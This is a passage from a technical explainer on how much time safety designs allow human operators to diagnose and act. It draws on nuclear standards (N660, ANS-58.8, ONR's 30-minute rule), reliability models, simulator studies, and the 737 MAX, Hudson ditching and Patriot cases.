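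Weston and colleagues tried to replace opinion with measurements of how long crews took in drills at the simulator for the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. They first asked operators and instructors to rate how hard it was to recognise the problem and decide what to do in each of nine drills, and planned to draw a separate curve for each level of difficulty. However, the ratings were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the crews' times. This counts against any method in which an analyst picks a curve based on how difficult the task looks.

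The researchers then ran the accidents that a risk study of LaSalle had identified as most important, and grouped the crews' actions by what the operators were doing. One group covered operating a system by hand before it started automatically. Where statistical tests allowed, they pooled the times within a group and fitted a log-normal curve to them. The resulting ten curves had a better foundation than the earlier ones, but they came from a single plant and some groups had few data points. Nobody had yet checked whether different analysts would put the same action in the same group.

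### Late decisions and wrong decisions

A time-reliability curve usually combines two failures: a crew may run out of time, or it may reach the wrong answer with time to spare. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC has used widely, also combines them. It starts with a 1 percent chance of failure for a diagnosis and 0.1 percent for an action, then multiplies these by eight factors, one of which is the time available. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for NRC staff, give these results when every other factor is normal:

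| Time available | Multiplier for diagnosis | Chance of failed diagnosis | Multiplier for action | Chance of failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | None | 100% | None | 100% |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| Nominal | 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Expansive | 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.001% |

SPAR-H's worksheet treats about two-thirds of the nominal diagnosis time as "barely adequate" and gives it a 10 percent chance of failure. If an analyst takes the nominal time to be the median crew's time, about 75 percent of crews in the log-normal example would be late. SPAR-H's figure is plausible only if the nominal time already includes a generous margin.

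Other factors in SPAR-H can outweigh time. Missing or misleading displays multiply the chance of failure by 50, and good displays halve it. A crew with extra time and a misleading display therefore has a 5 percent chance of a failed diagnosis ($0.01 \times 0.1 \times 50$), ten times that of a crew with nominal time and a good display.

IDHEAS-ECA calculates the two failures separately and then combines them:

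$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

$P_t$ is the chance that a crew working at a normal pace finishes too late. $P_c$ is the chance that the crew makes an error in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams, assuming there is enough time. Time pressure counts towards $P_c$ because a crew that hurries may finish on time but still make an error.

To estimate $P_c$, the analyst breaks the task into its critical steps and asks how each could fail. The basic error rate depends on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is, and how complex the task is. Seventeen other factors, such as fatigue or poor procedures, can then raise it. The NRC adds these increases together. If one factor would triple the error rate and another would double it, the total multiplier is $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, whereas multiplying the effects, as SPAR-H does, would give 6.

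Suppose 5 percent of decisions at the example gate would be wrong however long people had. With 10 minutes, the total chance of failure is about 17 percent. It falls to 8 percent with 15 minutes and 5.1 percent with 30. Allowing two hours instead of 30 minutes would lower the chance of failure by only another 0.1 of a percentage point. The true figures for short times would be higher, because this calculation leaves out the extra mistakes people make when they rush.

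### Why more time stops helping

The total chance of failure approaches 1 as $P_t$ approaches 1, however good the crew's judgement is, and falls only as far as $P_c$ as $P_t$ approaches zero. After comparing simulator times with plant records, the Oak Ridge researchers had also concluded that enough time is necessary but not sufficient for success.

Kozinsky and colleagues therefore included missed steps, wrong actions and the chance to recover from errors, as well as delays, in their simulation of operators. They compared its predictions for a failed relief valve with records from working plants and found general agreement, but the comparison covered only one kind of event and they called for more tests.

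Laboratory psychology shows the same levelling off in much simpler decisions. In a typical experiment, people watch a cloud of moving dots and judge which way most of them are drifting. A tone tells them to answer immediately, and the experimenter varies when it sounds. Answers given in the first fraction of a second are guesses. Accuracy then climbs quickly and levels off, a pattern known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. Psychologists often describe it with a curve of the form

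$$A(t) = A_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-(t - t_0)/\tau}\right) \quad \text{for } t > t_0$$

where $A$ is accuracy above guessing, $A_{\max}$ is its ceiling, $t_0$ is the time before the evidence has any effect, and $\tau$ sets how fast accuracy rises. Accuracy reaches 63 percent of its ceiling one $\tau$ after $t_0$ and 95 percent after three. Another three add less than 5 percent.

One explanation is that people collect evidence in small, noisy pieces. Averaging more pieces reduces the noise, but each new piece helps less than the last, and averaging cannot remove an error that affects all of them. These judgements take seconds, so the numbers do not apply to a control room, but the reasoning does. In the tank plant, an operator with a few more minutes can check the level gauge against the flow readings. But if every available instrument reads the same for a stopped pump and a split pipe, the operator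 will still be guessing after two hours. In that case, a moisture sensor on the floor would help more than a longer veto window.

Extra time can also let people catch and undo a mistake. The NRC lets analysts take credit for this only if the crew can return to the failed step and do it correctly, something alerts them to the error, someone is responsible for watching for that signal, and it comes early enough to act on. At an authorization gate, the first condition often isn't met. If the approved action is irreversible, extra time helps only before the approval. For example, once an operator has approved the standby pump and the reserve has drained through a split pipe, the crew cannot get the water back in the hour that remains.

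### How well do the methods predict real crews?

Between 2006 and 2010 an international project tested the main methods by comparing their predictions with the performance of the Halden crews. More than a dozen teams of analysts estimated the chance that crews would fail at particular actions, without seeing the results. Their estimates for the same action often differed by more than a factor of ten, and for some actions by more than a factor of a hundred. Most teams ranked the actions in roughly the right order of difficulty, but many underestimated the chance of failure for the hardest ones.

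Crews with the same amount of time succeeded or failed depending on what the control-room indicator showed. The crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then closed it, but it kept leaking. They then had five minutes to close a backup valve. For seven crews, the indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed, and none of them closed the backup valve in time. For the other seven, it showed the relief valve as open, and all of them closed the backup valve in time. A curve that depends only on the time available would give both groups the same chance of failure.

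In a follow-up study with crews from an American plant, several teams of analysts applied each method. Even teams using the same method reached different estimates, so the estimates depend on the analysts' judgement as well as the method. They are therefore more useful for finding the weakest gate in a plant than for showing that a particular gate fails less than once in a thousand times.

Simulator studies cannot easily measure such small probabilities. Engineers can run a pump until it breaks and count the failures, but according to the NRC's guide to simulator data, the human failures of most interest are unlikely to occur in a study. If 14 crews all succeed, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 19 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

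Lateness is easier to measure, because every run yields a time whether or not the crew fails. The NRC's guide recommends recording how much of the available time each crew used, to show how close it came to failing. For example, the faster of the guide's two feed-and-bleed crews used a little over a fifth of the hour it had. A designer can estimate $P_t$ from a few dozen such runs, provided the simulated faults are as hard and as unexpected as real ones. Estimating $P_c$ also requires scenarios in which the obvious action is wrong, because a crew that approves everything would pass any scenario in which it is right.

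## Which actions do nuclear and process-plant rules leave to a person?

Nuclear designers had to choose which actions to leave to operators long before anyone could estimate how often operators would fail, so they used time instead. By the early 1970s many followed a "ten-minute rule", under which a plant's safety could not depend on operator action during the first ten minutes of an accident. This is one of the earliest cases of engineers treating human decision time as a design limit. Bott and Haas found no written statement of the rule and no basis for it, and designers often used other intervals.

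The draft standard N660 began in 1973 as an attempt to write the rule down. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, voted against the first draft in 1974. It wanted more automation and suggested margins as long as an hour. A 1976 draft allowed 10 minutes for moderately frequent events and 20 minutes for anything rarer and more severe. By 1982 the figures were 5 minutes for moderately frequent events, 10 for infrequent ones and 20 for the most severe. The committee that wrote the standard accepted that it had no data to justify particular values, which helps explain why proposals ranged from 5 minutes to an hour.

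### The two time tests in N660

N660 applies to actions that operators must take to keep a plant within its design limits during the accidents its designers planned for. The designer has to show that each action passes two tests.

Time Test 1 sets the minimum time between the first alarm and the operator's first action, which is the 5, 10 or 20 minutes given above. Only automatic systems may protect the plant during that time, while the operators work out what has happened and plan a response.

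Time Test 2 covers the action itself. It allows 45 seconds for each manipulation, which includes turning a switch and checking a light or meter to confirm the effect. It also adds a fixed time for noticing a simple cue and planning the response, which is one minute for moderately frequent events. The designer may leave out this added time when the action immediately follows the Test 1 interval, because the operator has already had time to plan.

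In minutes, the two tests together require

$$T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{alarm}} - T_{\text{equipment}} \geq M + F + 0.75\,n$$

where $M$ is the Test 1 interval, $F$ is the fixed allowance and $n$ is the number of manipulations.

In the tank plant, the left side was 20 minutes. If starting the standby pump takes four manipulations, Test 2 uses 3 of those minutes and leaves 17 for Test 1. The operators may therefore start the pump if the fault is moderately frequent or infrequent. If the fault is in the most severe class, the design falls 3 minutes short, and the designer must either automate the pump or change the plant so that the tank lasts longer.

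Beare and colleagues compared Test 1 with the slow-end times from their simulator. For eight of the ten events, these times were within the interval allowed. For fuel damage, the crews needed 22 seconds and the draft allowed 20 minutes. For two moderately frequent events, the 5 minutes allowed were too short, by 22 seconds for the condenser leak and by 87 seconds for the loss of vacuum, although timing for the loss of vacuum had started before any alarm. Beare and colleagues called the constants "arbitrary". They considered a different clause the most important part of N660. It required displays clear enough for the operator to see the need for an action without much diagnosis.

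The tests also did not account for operators taking the wrong action. Bott and Haas point out that the draft set times for correct actions and did not address the irreversible consequences of wrong ones. For example, an operator who had 20 minutes and used them to pump the reserve out through a split pipe would have met both tests.

### From N660 to ANS-58.8

The American Nuclear Society (ANS) published a finished version in 1984 as ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. The standard kept the basic choice between relying on an operator and providing automatic protection or a redesign. It also allowed designers to leave a safety action to an operator only if one error in one manipulation would not push the plant past its design requirements, a rule quoted in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997).

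In the tank plant, that rule would bar the designer from leaving the pump to an operator, since one wrong press could lose the reserve. An automatic controller that starts the pump whenever the level is low could lose it the same way. The designer would have to add a sensor that distinguishes the two faults, or a second reserve.

The next edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), sets minimum times that a plant's design must provide before its safety analysis can count on an operator to act. ANS calculates diagnosis time and action time separately. The figures do not predict how fast operators will work, and ANS did not intend them for writing procedures or training crews.

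The NRC hoped to make this edition its official guidance on which actions to automate. Its independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), objected in *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995). The committee found "no technical basis" for the minimum times and said that comparison with simulator results did not show the times to be suitably cautious. Three members added that NRC staff had relied partly on EPRI's Operator Reliability Experiments, which nobody had independently reviewed and whose data the staff had not seen. The NRC tried again a year later with *Draft Regulatory Guide; Issuance, Availability* (1996), which listed the committee's objections and invited the public to send supporting data.

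The current edition is ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024, according to its *LLWRCC Org Chart*. Its stated scope is how a plant should identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time limits on its manual actions. The title no longer includes the word "design", and the scope now includes checking and recording those times at a working plant.

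### The 30-minute rule

European regulators chose a longer and simpler figure. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to handle any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. Its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, explains the rule and compares it with international versions.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021) describes its reference levels as practices that the member regulators have agreed to expect. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant as examples of a cautious minimum. Analysts still have to justify these times for the particular reactor.

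WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the event that begins the accident, whereas ONR counts them from the moment the operators learn that the plant needs protection. The difference is small for most sudden faults. But if a slow leak takes 10 minutes to trigger an alarm, operators might have to act 20 minutes after the alarm under WENRA's wording, while they would have the full 30 under ONR's.

ONR has not adopted the 60-minute figure for work in the field. When the control room sends someone to a valve, the designer allows at least 30 minutes for diagnosis and then adds the time for giving instructions, walking there and doing the job. If those took 5, 10 and 20 minutes, the total would be 65 minutes, which is longer than the 60-minute figure allows.

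The 30-minute figure is a design principle. ONR states that it "is not based on a systematic analysis" of how long operators need, since any such time would depend on the event and the plant. It is meant to make designers provide safety systems large enough to run unaided just after an accident starts, when many alarms are sounding, nobody yet understands the situation, and operators are most likely to make mistakes. The rule is therefore not evidence that people need half an hour, or that half an hour is enough; the slowest Halden crew took 41 minutes to diagnose the hidden tube rupture.

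### A timeline in minutes

ONR asks designers to set out each response on a timeline. The case below uses the earlier tank plant and its 6-minute pump, but with a larger tank.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The plant needs the standby pump |
| 1 | An alarm tells the operators |
| 18 | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act |
| 31 | The safety analysis may begin to count on their action |
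| 36 | The operators finish starting the pump |
| 45 | Last moment at which starting the pump prevents harm |
| 51 | The tank runs dry |

The operators need 5 minutes to start the pump. They are ready at minute 18, but analysts have to assume that they wait until minute 31, half an hour after the alarm. Those 13 minutes protect the plant if the designer has underestimated how long diagnosis takes. On that assumption, the operators still finish 9 minutes before the last safe moment.

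Thirty minutes is a minimum, so a longer diagnosis delays every later step. If the operators were not ready until minute 34, they would finish at minute 39 in the analysis, still in time. If they took 41 minutes to diagnose the fault, as the slowest Halden crew did, they would be ready at minute 42 and finish at minute 47, 2 minutes too late. ONR expects designers to estimate the diagnosis time cautiously and to check whether a foreseeable delay could suddenly turn a safe response into a failed one.

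If the tank were smaller and ran dry at minute 31, the last safe moment would be minute 25. Under ONR's rule, the analysis cannot count on the operators before minute 31, so it would have them finishing at minute 36, which is 11 minutes late. This would be the result even if the operators were ready at minute 18 and finished at minute 23, with 2 minutes to spare. Training operators to respond faster would therefore not help.

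The designer can automate the pump, which removes the human delay from the calculation, or enlarge the tank. If the water drains at a steady rate, the tank has to be about 35 percent larger for the supply to last 42 minutes instead of 31, and about 65 percent larger to restore the original 9-minute margin. ONR gives, as an example of an adequately sized system, one with enough cooling water to avoid early manual action.

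With the smaller tank, the same plant and crew could pass N660, the American draft, but fail the British rule. If starting the pump took six manipulations, N660 would have allowed 4.5 minutes for them. By the draft's calculation, the operators would finish at minute 15.5 for an infrequent event, well before the limit at minute 25. For the most severe class of event, they would finish at minute 25.5 and miss the limit by 30 seconds.

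### Starting a safety system and cancelling it

During the first half hour, operators in Britain may start a safety system before its automatic trigger does. If the system does not work properly, they may restore it or bring the plant to a safe state another way. But the design should prevent them from switching off or weakening a system that is working correctly while a protection signal still requires it. The automatic start therefore has neither a consent gate nor a veto window.

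The rules treat the two actions differently because the consequences of a mistake differ. An operator who starts emergency cooling too early usually loses the owner some production, but one who wrongly cancels it removes the plant's protection just when it is needed. At Three Mile Island, the crew misread the water level and so cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

Leaving the start button free and locking the stop button suits only systems that are safe to start. ONR allows an early manual start only if it does not impair the safety system's overall action. If a pipe has split, starting the standby pump would itself cause the damage, so a designer could not rely on this arrangement alone.

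### When less than 30 minutes is acceptable

ONR gives a crane driver as an example of an acceptable exception. The driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane, which puts it in a safe state. ONR might accept a response time well under 30 minutes here because the driver has almost nothing to diagnose.

An owner can argue for a shorter time if the signal is clear, the action is simple, nothing else competes for the operator's attention, and the operator has the necessary equipment to hand and can see at once whether the action has worked. Most of these conditions describe a practised reaction, so the rule allows shorter times for quick reflexes but not for decisions that need thought.

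Older plants may also rely on early operator action if the owner can show that automation is not reasonably practicable. The owner must account for the time operators spend on other tasks and leave a margin for uncertainty. WENRA also asks for a justification and clear written procedures that crews regularly practise in a full simulator.

The 30-minute rule does not cover accidents more severe than the plant was designed to handle. For these accidents, ONR accepts realistic estimates of how long operators take to act, but it tells inspectors to treat claims of early action with considerable caution. Operators have faced such accidents only in exercises, and training simulators may model them poorly.

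### Why the United States set no fixed time

In 1978 the NRC opened Issue B-17 to decide whether to set a time criterion and whether to require plants to automate more urgent actions. The NRC's 1982 assessment, described in its *Item B-17*, assumed that automatic controls would fail once in 10,000 demands. It assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On those figures, automating an early action would prevent 99 percent of its failures.

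The NRC also assumed that operator error accounted for 40 percent of a plant's total risk. Yet it estimated that more automation would avoid only 7,800 person-rem (a unit for the combined radiation dose of everyone exposed) across all American plants. This would cost $72 million, or about $9,200 per person-rem. The NRC gave the issue medium priority.

The benefit may look small partly because the NRC's calculation appears to count the operators' small role twice. The NRC attributed 56,000 person-rem to operator error early in an accident, and assumed that operators took 10 percent of early actions and that automation would take over half of those. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2,800 person-rem, its published estimate for early actions. But the 56,000 already covered only the operators' share of the risk. Leaving out the 10 percent step, and the matching one for later actions, would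 make the total benefit about five times larger. The NRC warned that a better analysis could change its result by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

In 2000 the NRC closed Generic Issue B-17 with no new requirement, citing improvements since Three Mile Island that included better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures, and a risk study of every operating plant. ACRS's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) supported the decision and the staff's argument that further automation would not be cost-effective. The committee still wanted to see the staff's evaluation of ANS-58.8 before any endorsement. These improvements probably help operators respond correctly, but none guarantees them a minimum time to act.

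However, American plants could not freely replace automatic systems with operators. In its 1997 notice, the NRC warned that more owners had recently relied inappropriately on operators instead of automatic systems. It repeated earlier guidance that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". The NRC used the 1984 edition of ANS-58.8 to review such changes, though owners could justify different response times with their own analysis.

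At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the emergency pumps draw on a storage tank after a loss of coolant, and the crew must switch them to another source before the tank is empty. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes for the switch. The approved design had involved more than ten manual actions. At the 45 seconds per action given in N660, ten actions would take 7.5 minutes, not counting time for diagnosis or mistakes.

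NRC inspectors found too little evidence that crews could act in time in the hardest case, in which a valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the owner had timed crews without the extra steps the failure would require. Reviewing each action separately lets regulators match the time to the task, but the result depends on how realistic the test is. A fixed 30 minutes is less precise, but an owner cannot shorten it by timing crews on an easier version of the fault.

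### How much margin to add to a measured time

The NRC also considered margins for fires, when operators may have to leave the control room and work valves or breakers by hand. Its 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) describes how to check that they can do this in time. The plant's staff calculate the time available, time a crew carrying out the action, and compare the two.

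A demonstration is usually easier than a real fire. The crew may not have to find a way through smoke, force a stiff valve, step over hoses or put on breathing apparatus. Other crews may also be slower than the one that was timed. The NRC therefore wants time added to the measured time, unless the demonstration or the estimate of the time available already allows for these difficulties.

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much time to add to what a crew needs in a demonstration of these actions. A search had found no measurements that fitted the problem, and the times in ANS-58.8 seemed too general and probably too cautious for most of the actions. The panel's discussions suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so a crew that takes 15 minutes in the demonstration should have 30 available. The aim was high confidence that the action would rarely fail, for example 1 percent of the time.

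Whether doubling the time achieves that depends on how much crews vary. In the log-normal example, allowing twice the median time left 0.7 percent of decisions late with the NRC's $\sigma$, but 12 percent with a $\sigma$ of 0.6. If the demonstration crew were faster than the median, more decisions would be late.

The factor of two never became a rule. The nuclear industry objected to a single margin, and the NRC withdrew the regulation it had convened the panel for. NUREG-1852 keeps the exercise as an illustration and states that analysts need not always use the factor. In its replies to public comments, the NRC explained that a plant must still add more time when its demonstration and calculations leave out more uncertainty. This is more sensible than doubling every measurement, but it relies on plant staff recognising what their demonstration left out.

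### Alarms in process plants

Oil, gas and chemical plants approach the problem by considering the risk that an operator's response would remove. The International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineers' body, defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a signal that arrives too late for anyone to act on is not an alarm. ISA's alarm standard, ISA-18.2, defines a safety alarm as one that the plant has classified as critical to process safety or human life. ISA says these alarms belong to a "highly managed" class with extra requirements.

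*Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) explains that engineers usually count risk reduction in factors of ten. Suppose a fault would cause an explosion once in 10 years if nothing stopped it. If the operator responds correctly to nine alarms in ten, the risk falls by a factor of 10, to one explosion in 100 years. An automatic shutdown that works 99 times in 100 reduces it by another factor of 100, to one in 10,000 years. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two protections fail independently. If the alarm and the shutdown rely on the same gauge and it sticks, both may fail at once.

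An ordinary alarm is usually limited to a risk reduction factor of 10. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes an alarm and its operator as a "low integrity" function up to that level. Above it, they count as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown, and the owner has to follow IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarm systems, sets the same limit. According to *Alarm system management procedures*, a forum post that summarises EEMUA 191, an alarm above the limit must also be independent of the ordinary control system.

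In assessing Issue B-17, the NRC assumed that stressed operators would fail only once in 100 demands. A British chemical plant would have to meet the stricter standard to claim the same failure rate.

Published minimum times are harder to find. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a guide from the consultancy Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room, though individual companies set the figure in their own procedures. A 10-minute minimum would be too short for the crew in the first tank example, who typically needed 14. The guide also requires an operator to be present whenever the fault could occur, so a plant cannot count on someone who is out unloading a tanker.

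Process plants can accept shorter times partly because the operator often acts before the automatic system does. *Saved by the Bell*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, places operator intervention before the safety instrumented system, which takes the process to a safe state if the operator does not correct the problem. Owners have good reason to give the operator a chance, because an unplanned shutdown at an oil refinery can cost more than $1 million an hour. A late response usually means lost production if there is a working shutdown system behind the alarm, but it could cause an accident if there isn't.

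*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm, while others claim it reduces risk by a factor of up to 100. On THERP's curve, a factor of 10 is roughly consistent with 10 minutes for diagnosis, but a factor of 100 requires 20 minutes, before counting mistakes in carrying out the action. A company that allows its operators only 10 to 15 minutes therefore has little basis for claiming a factor of 100.

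## What happens when a design allows a person only seconds?

Pilots and missile crews sometimes have less than a minute to respond to a fault or a threat, compared with the 10 to 30 minutes that many plant designers reserve for automatic protection. In the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, the ditching of US Airways Flight 1549 and the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the outcome depended on how long the crew needed to understand what was happening. The collision-avoidance system on airliners gives pilots only about five seconds to respond, but they have almost nothing to work out in that time.

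### Boeing's assumption about 737 MAX pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both aircraft, a sensor gave false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. Those readings activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

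MCAS acted without waiting for approval. Boeing relied on the pilots to notice an unwanted movement and override it. This resembles a veto, except that the action had already begun. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared what Boeing expected of the pilots with the flight recordings.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer's movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the stabilizer with two switches and then adjust it by hand. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft.

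The passage about immediate action gives no number of seconds, but a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that federal guidelines assume a pilot will respond within 4 seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer for 9 seconds, and the captain began to correct it about 3 seconds after it stopped, or about 12 seconds after the movement began. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again. He countered that too, and the crew then discussed the two switches and used them. But the stabilizer was still out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder showed movements that suggest the power was back on. MCAS then pushed the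 nose down once more.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS first moved the stabilizer for 10 seconds. It later acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely. After the stabilizer had moved several times, the captain cut power to its trim motor. He then switched it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off again. Rasmussen would call this small experiment knowledge-based behaviour, and it worked because the crew had enough time and altitude to try it.

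All three crews countered the early movements with the switches on the control wheel, a practised reaction. But they needed to diagnose the problem to realise that the movement would keep returning until they cut the power. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise a *continuous* movement as a runaway stabilizer, but this movement stopped after 9 or 10 seconds and came back 5 seconds after each correction.

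Other alerts made the diagnosis harder. The same false reading set off the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it moved the stabilizer without simulating the faulty sensor, so the pilots faced none of these alerts. The owner of the Salem nuclear plant had made a similar mistake by timing crews without the extra steps that a failed valve would require.

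FAA rules require stronger safeguards against more severe hazards. Because Boeing assumed that the crew would respond in time, it classed unintended MCAS operation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That classification helped to justify a design in which a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS and the crew then had to respond quickly.

### What changed after the 737 MAX crashes

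The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault when they assume pilots will respond to it immediately and correctly, and that they change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently. The NTSB also called for tested methods of checking such assumptions, certification guidance that includes those methods, and cockpit systems that show crews which action comes first. It 
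also recommended warning foreign regulators, whose aircraft might have the same weakness.

The FAA's main circular on safety assessments dated from 1988. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry noted that nobody had a method for evaluating how likely human error was in a particular design. Manufacturers had therefore relied for decades on an assumption they could not properly test.

Before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing revised MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. MCAS can now act only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. These changes protect passengers even if the crew takes a minute to work out what is wrong.

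In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required airliners certified after December 2022 to have an alerting system that helps crews set priorities. Congress later exempted two more versions of the 737 MAX, provided that Boeing added another source of data on the wing's angle and a way to silence the stick shaker. This condition directly addresses one of the distractions on the accident flights, but it is narrower than the general requirement.

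The FAA revised its system safety rules in August 2024 and replaced the 1988 circular. The new circular, AC 25.1309-1B, lets a manufacturer assume the crew will act correctly if pilots can do so in the time available, without exceptional skill and without neglecting other safety tasks. This requirement is close to the basic timing condition for an authorization gate. Applying it still depends on realistic evidence of how long pilots take, which Boeing's simulator tests had failed to provide.

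### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ditched it in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

After US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in 2009, investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in an Airbus simulator in Toulouse to find out whether the captain could have returned to an airport. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) reports that 7 of 13 attempts to reach LaGuardia succeeded, as did 1 of 2 attempts to reach Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey. But these pilots knew in advance what would happen, and they turned for the runway as soon as the engines failed. When investigators added a 35-second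 delay for recognising the problem and choosing a course, the simulated aircraft crashed.

A single delayed run is not enough to determine exactly when returning became impossible. Later calculations put the limit at about 16 seconds after the bird strike. By that estimate, 16 seconds were available for a decision that realistically required 35, a time margin of minus 19 seconds. A gate with the same margin would fail nearly every time, however skilled the approver.

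Sullenberger took longer than 35 seconds to rule out LaGuardia. About 20 seconds after the bird strike, he told the controller he was turning back. By about a minute after the strike, he had decided he could not make the runway and said they might end up in the Hudson. In between, the crew assessed the engines, tried to restart them and began the emergency checklist. A pilot who skipped those steps might have turned for LaGuardia in time, but might also have abandoned a flight path that could have worked if an engine had restarted.

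The NTSB concluded that the immediate turns in the simulator did not allow for the time a real crew needs, according to investigation documents quoted by CBS News. It also concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. That judgement holds even if a perfect turn would have worked, because Sullenberger could not have known that at the time, as CBS News noted. An aircraft that fell just short of LaGuardia would have come down in a crowded part of the city, while the river left far more room for error.

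Sullenberger took one useful step that needed no diagnosis when he started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity, before the checklist called for it. If the main engines had recovered, the early start would have done almost no harm. Designers can apply the same reasoning to a gate by letting low-risk, reversible steps go ahead while a person considers the one that matters.

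Airbus had written the checklist for a failure of both engines at high altitude, where a crew would have more time. This crew completed only about a third of it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a separate checklist for a failure of both engines at low altitude. A shorter checklist can put the few most important steps first.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's mobile air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

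*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on more than 35 years of work on how people use air-defence systems, describes Patriot's two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the authorisation is a consent gate. In automatic mode, the operator has a veto window, and Patriot fires by default if the window times out. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

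An RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an electronic query that should make a friendly aircraft identify itself, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

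*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the time for this decision as less than 10 seconds. The two accounts may measure from different events, such as the first warning and the point when the crew had to commit, but neither explains the difference. The difference greatly affects how many checks a crew could finish in time. If checking a track takes a crew a median of 30 seconds, with a logarithmic spread of 0.6, about 12 percent of checks would take longer than a minute, but about 97 percent would take longer than 10 seconds.

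More time would have helped only if it brought better evidence. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly flights. Patriot's software used criteria for anti-radiation missiles so broad that they covered weapons from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Patriot crew therefore had incomplete and misleading evidence, much like the seven Halden crews misled by the valve indicator.

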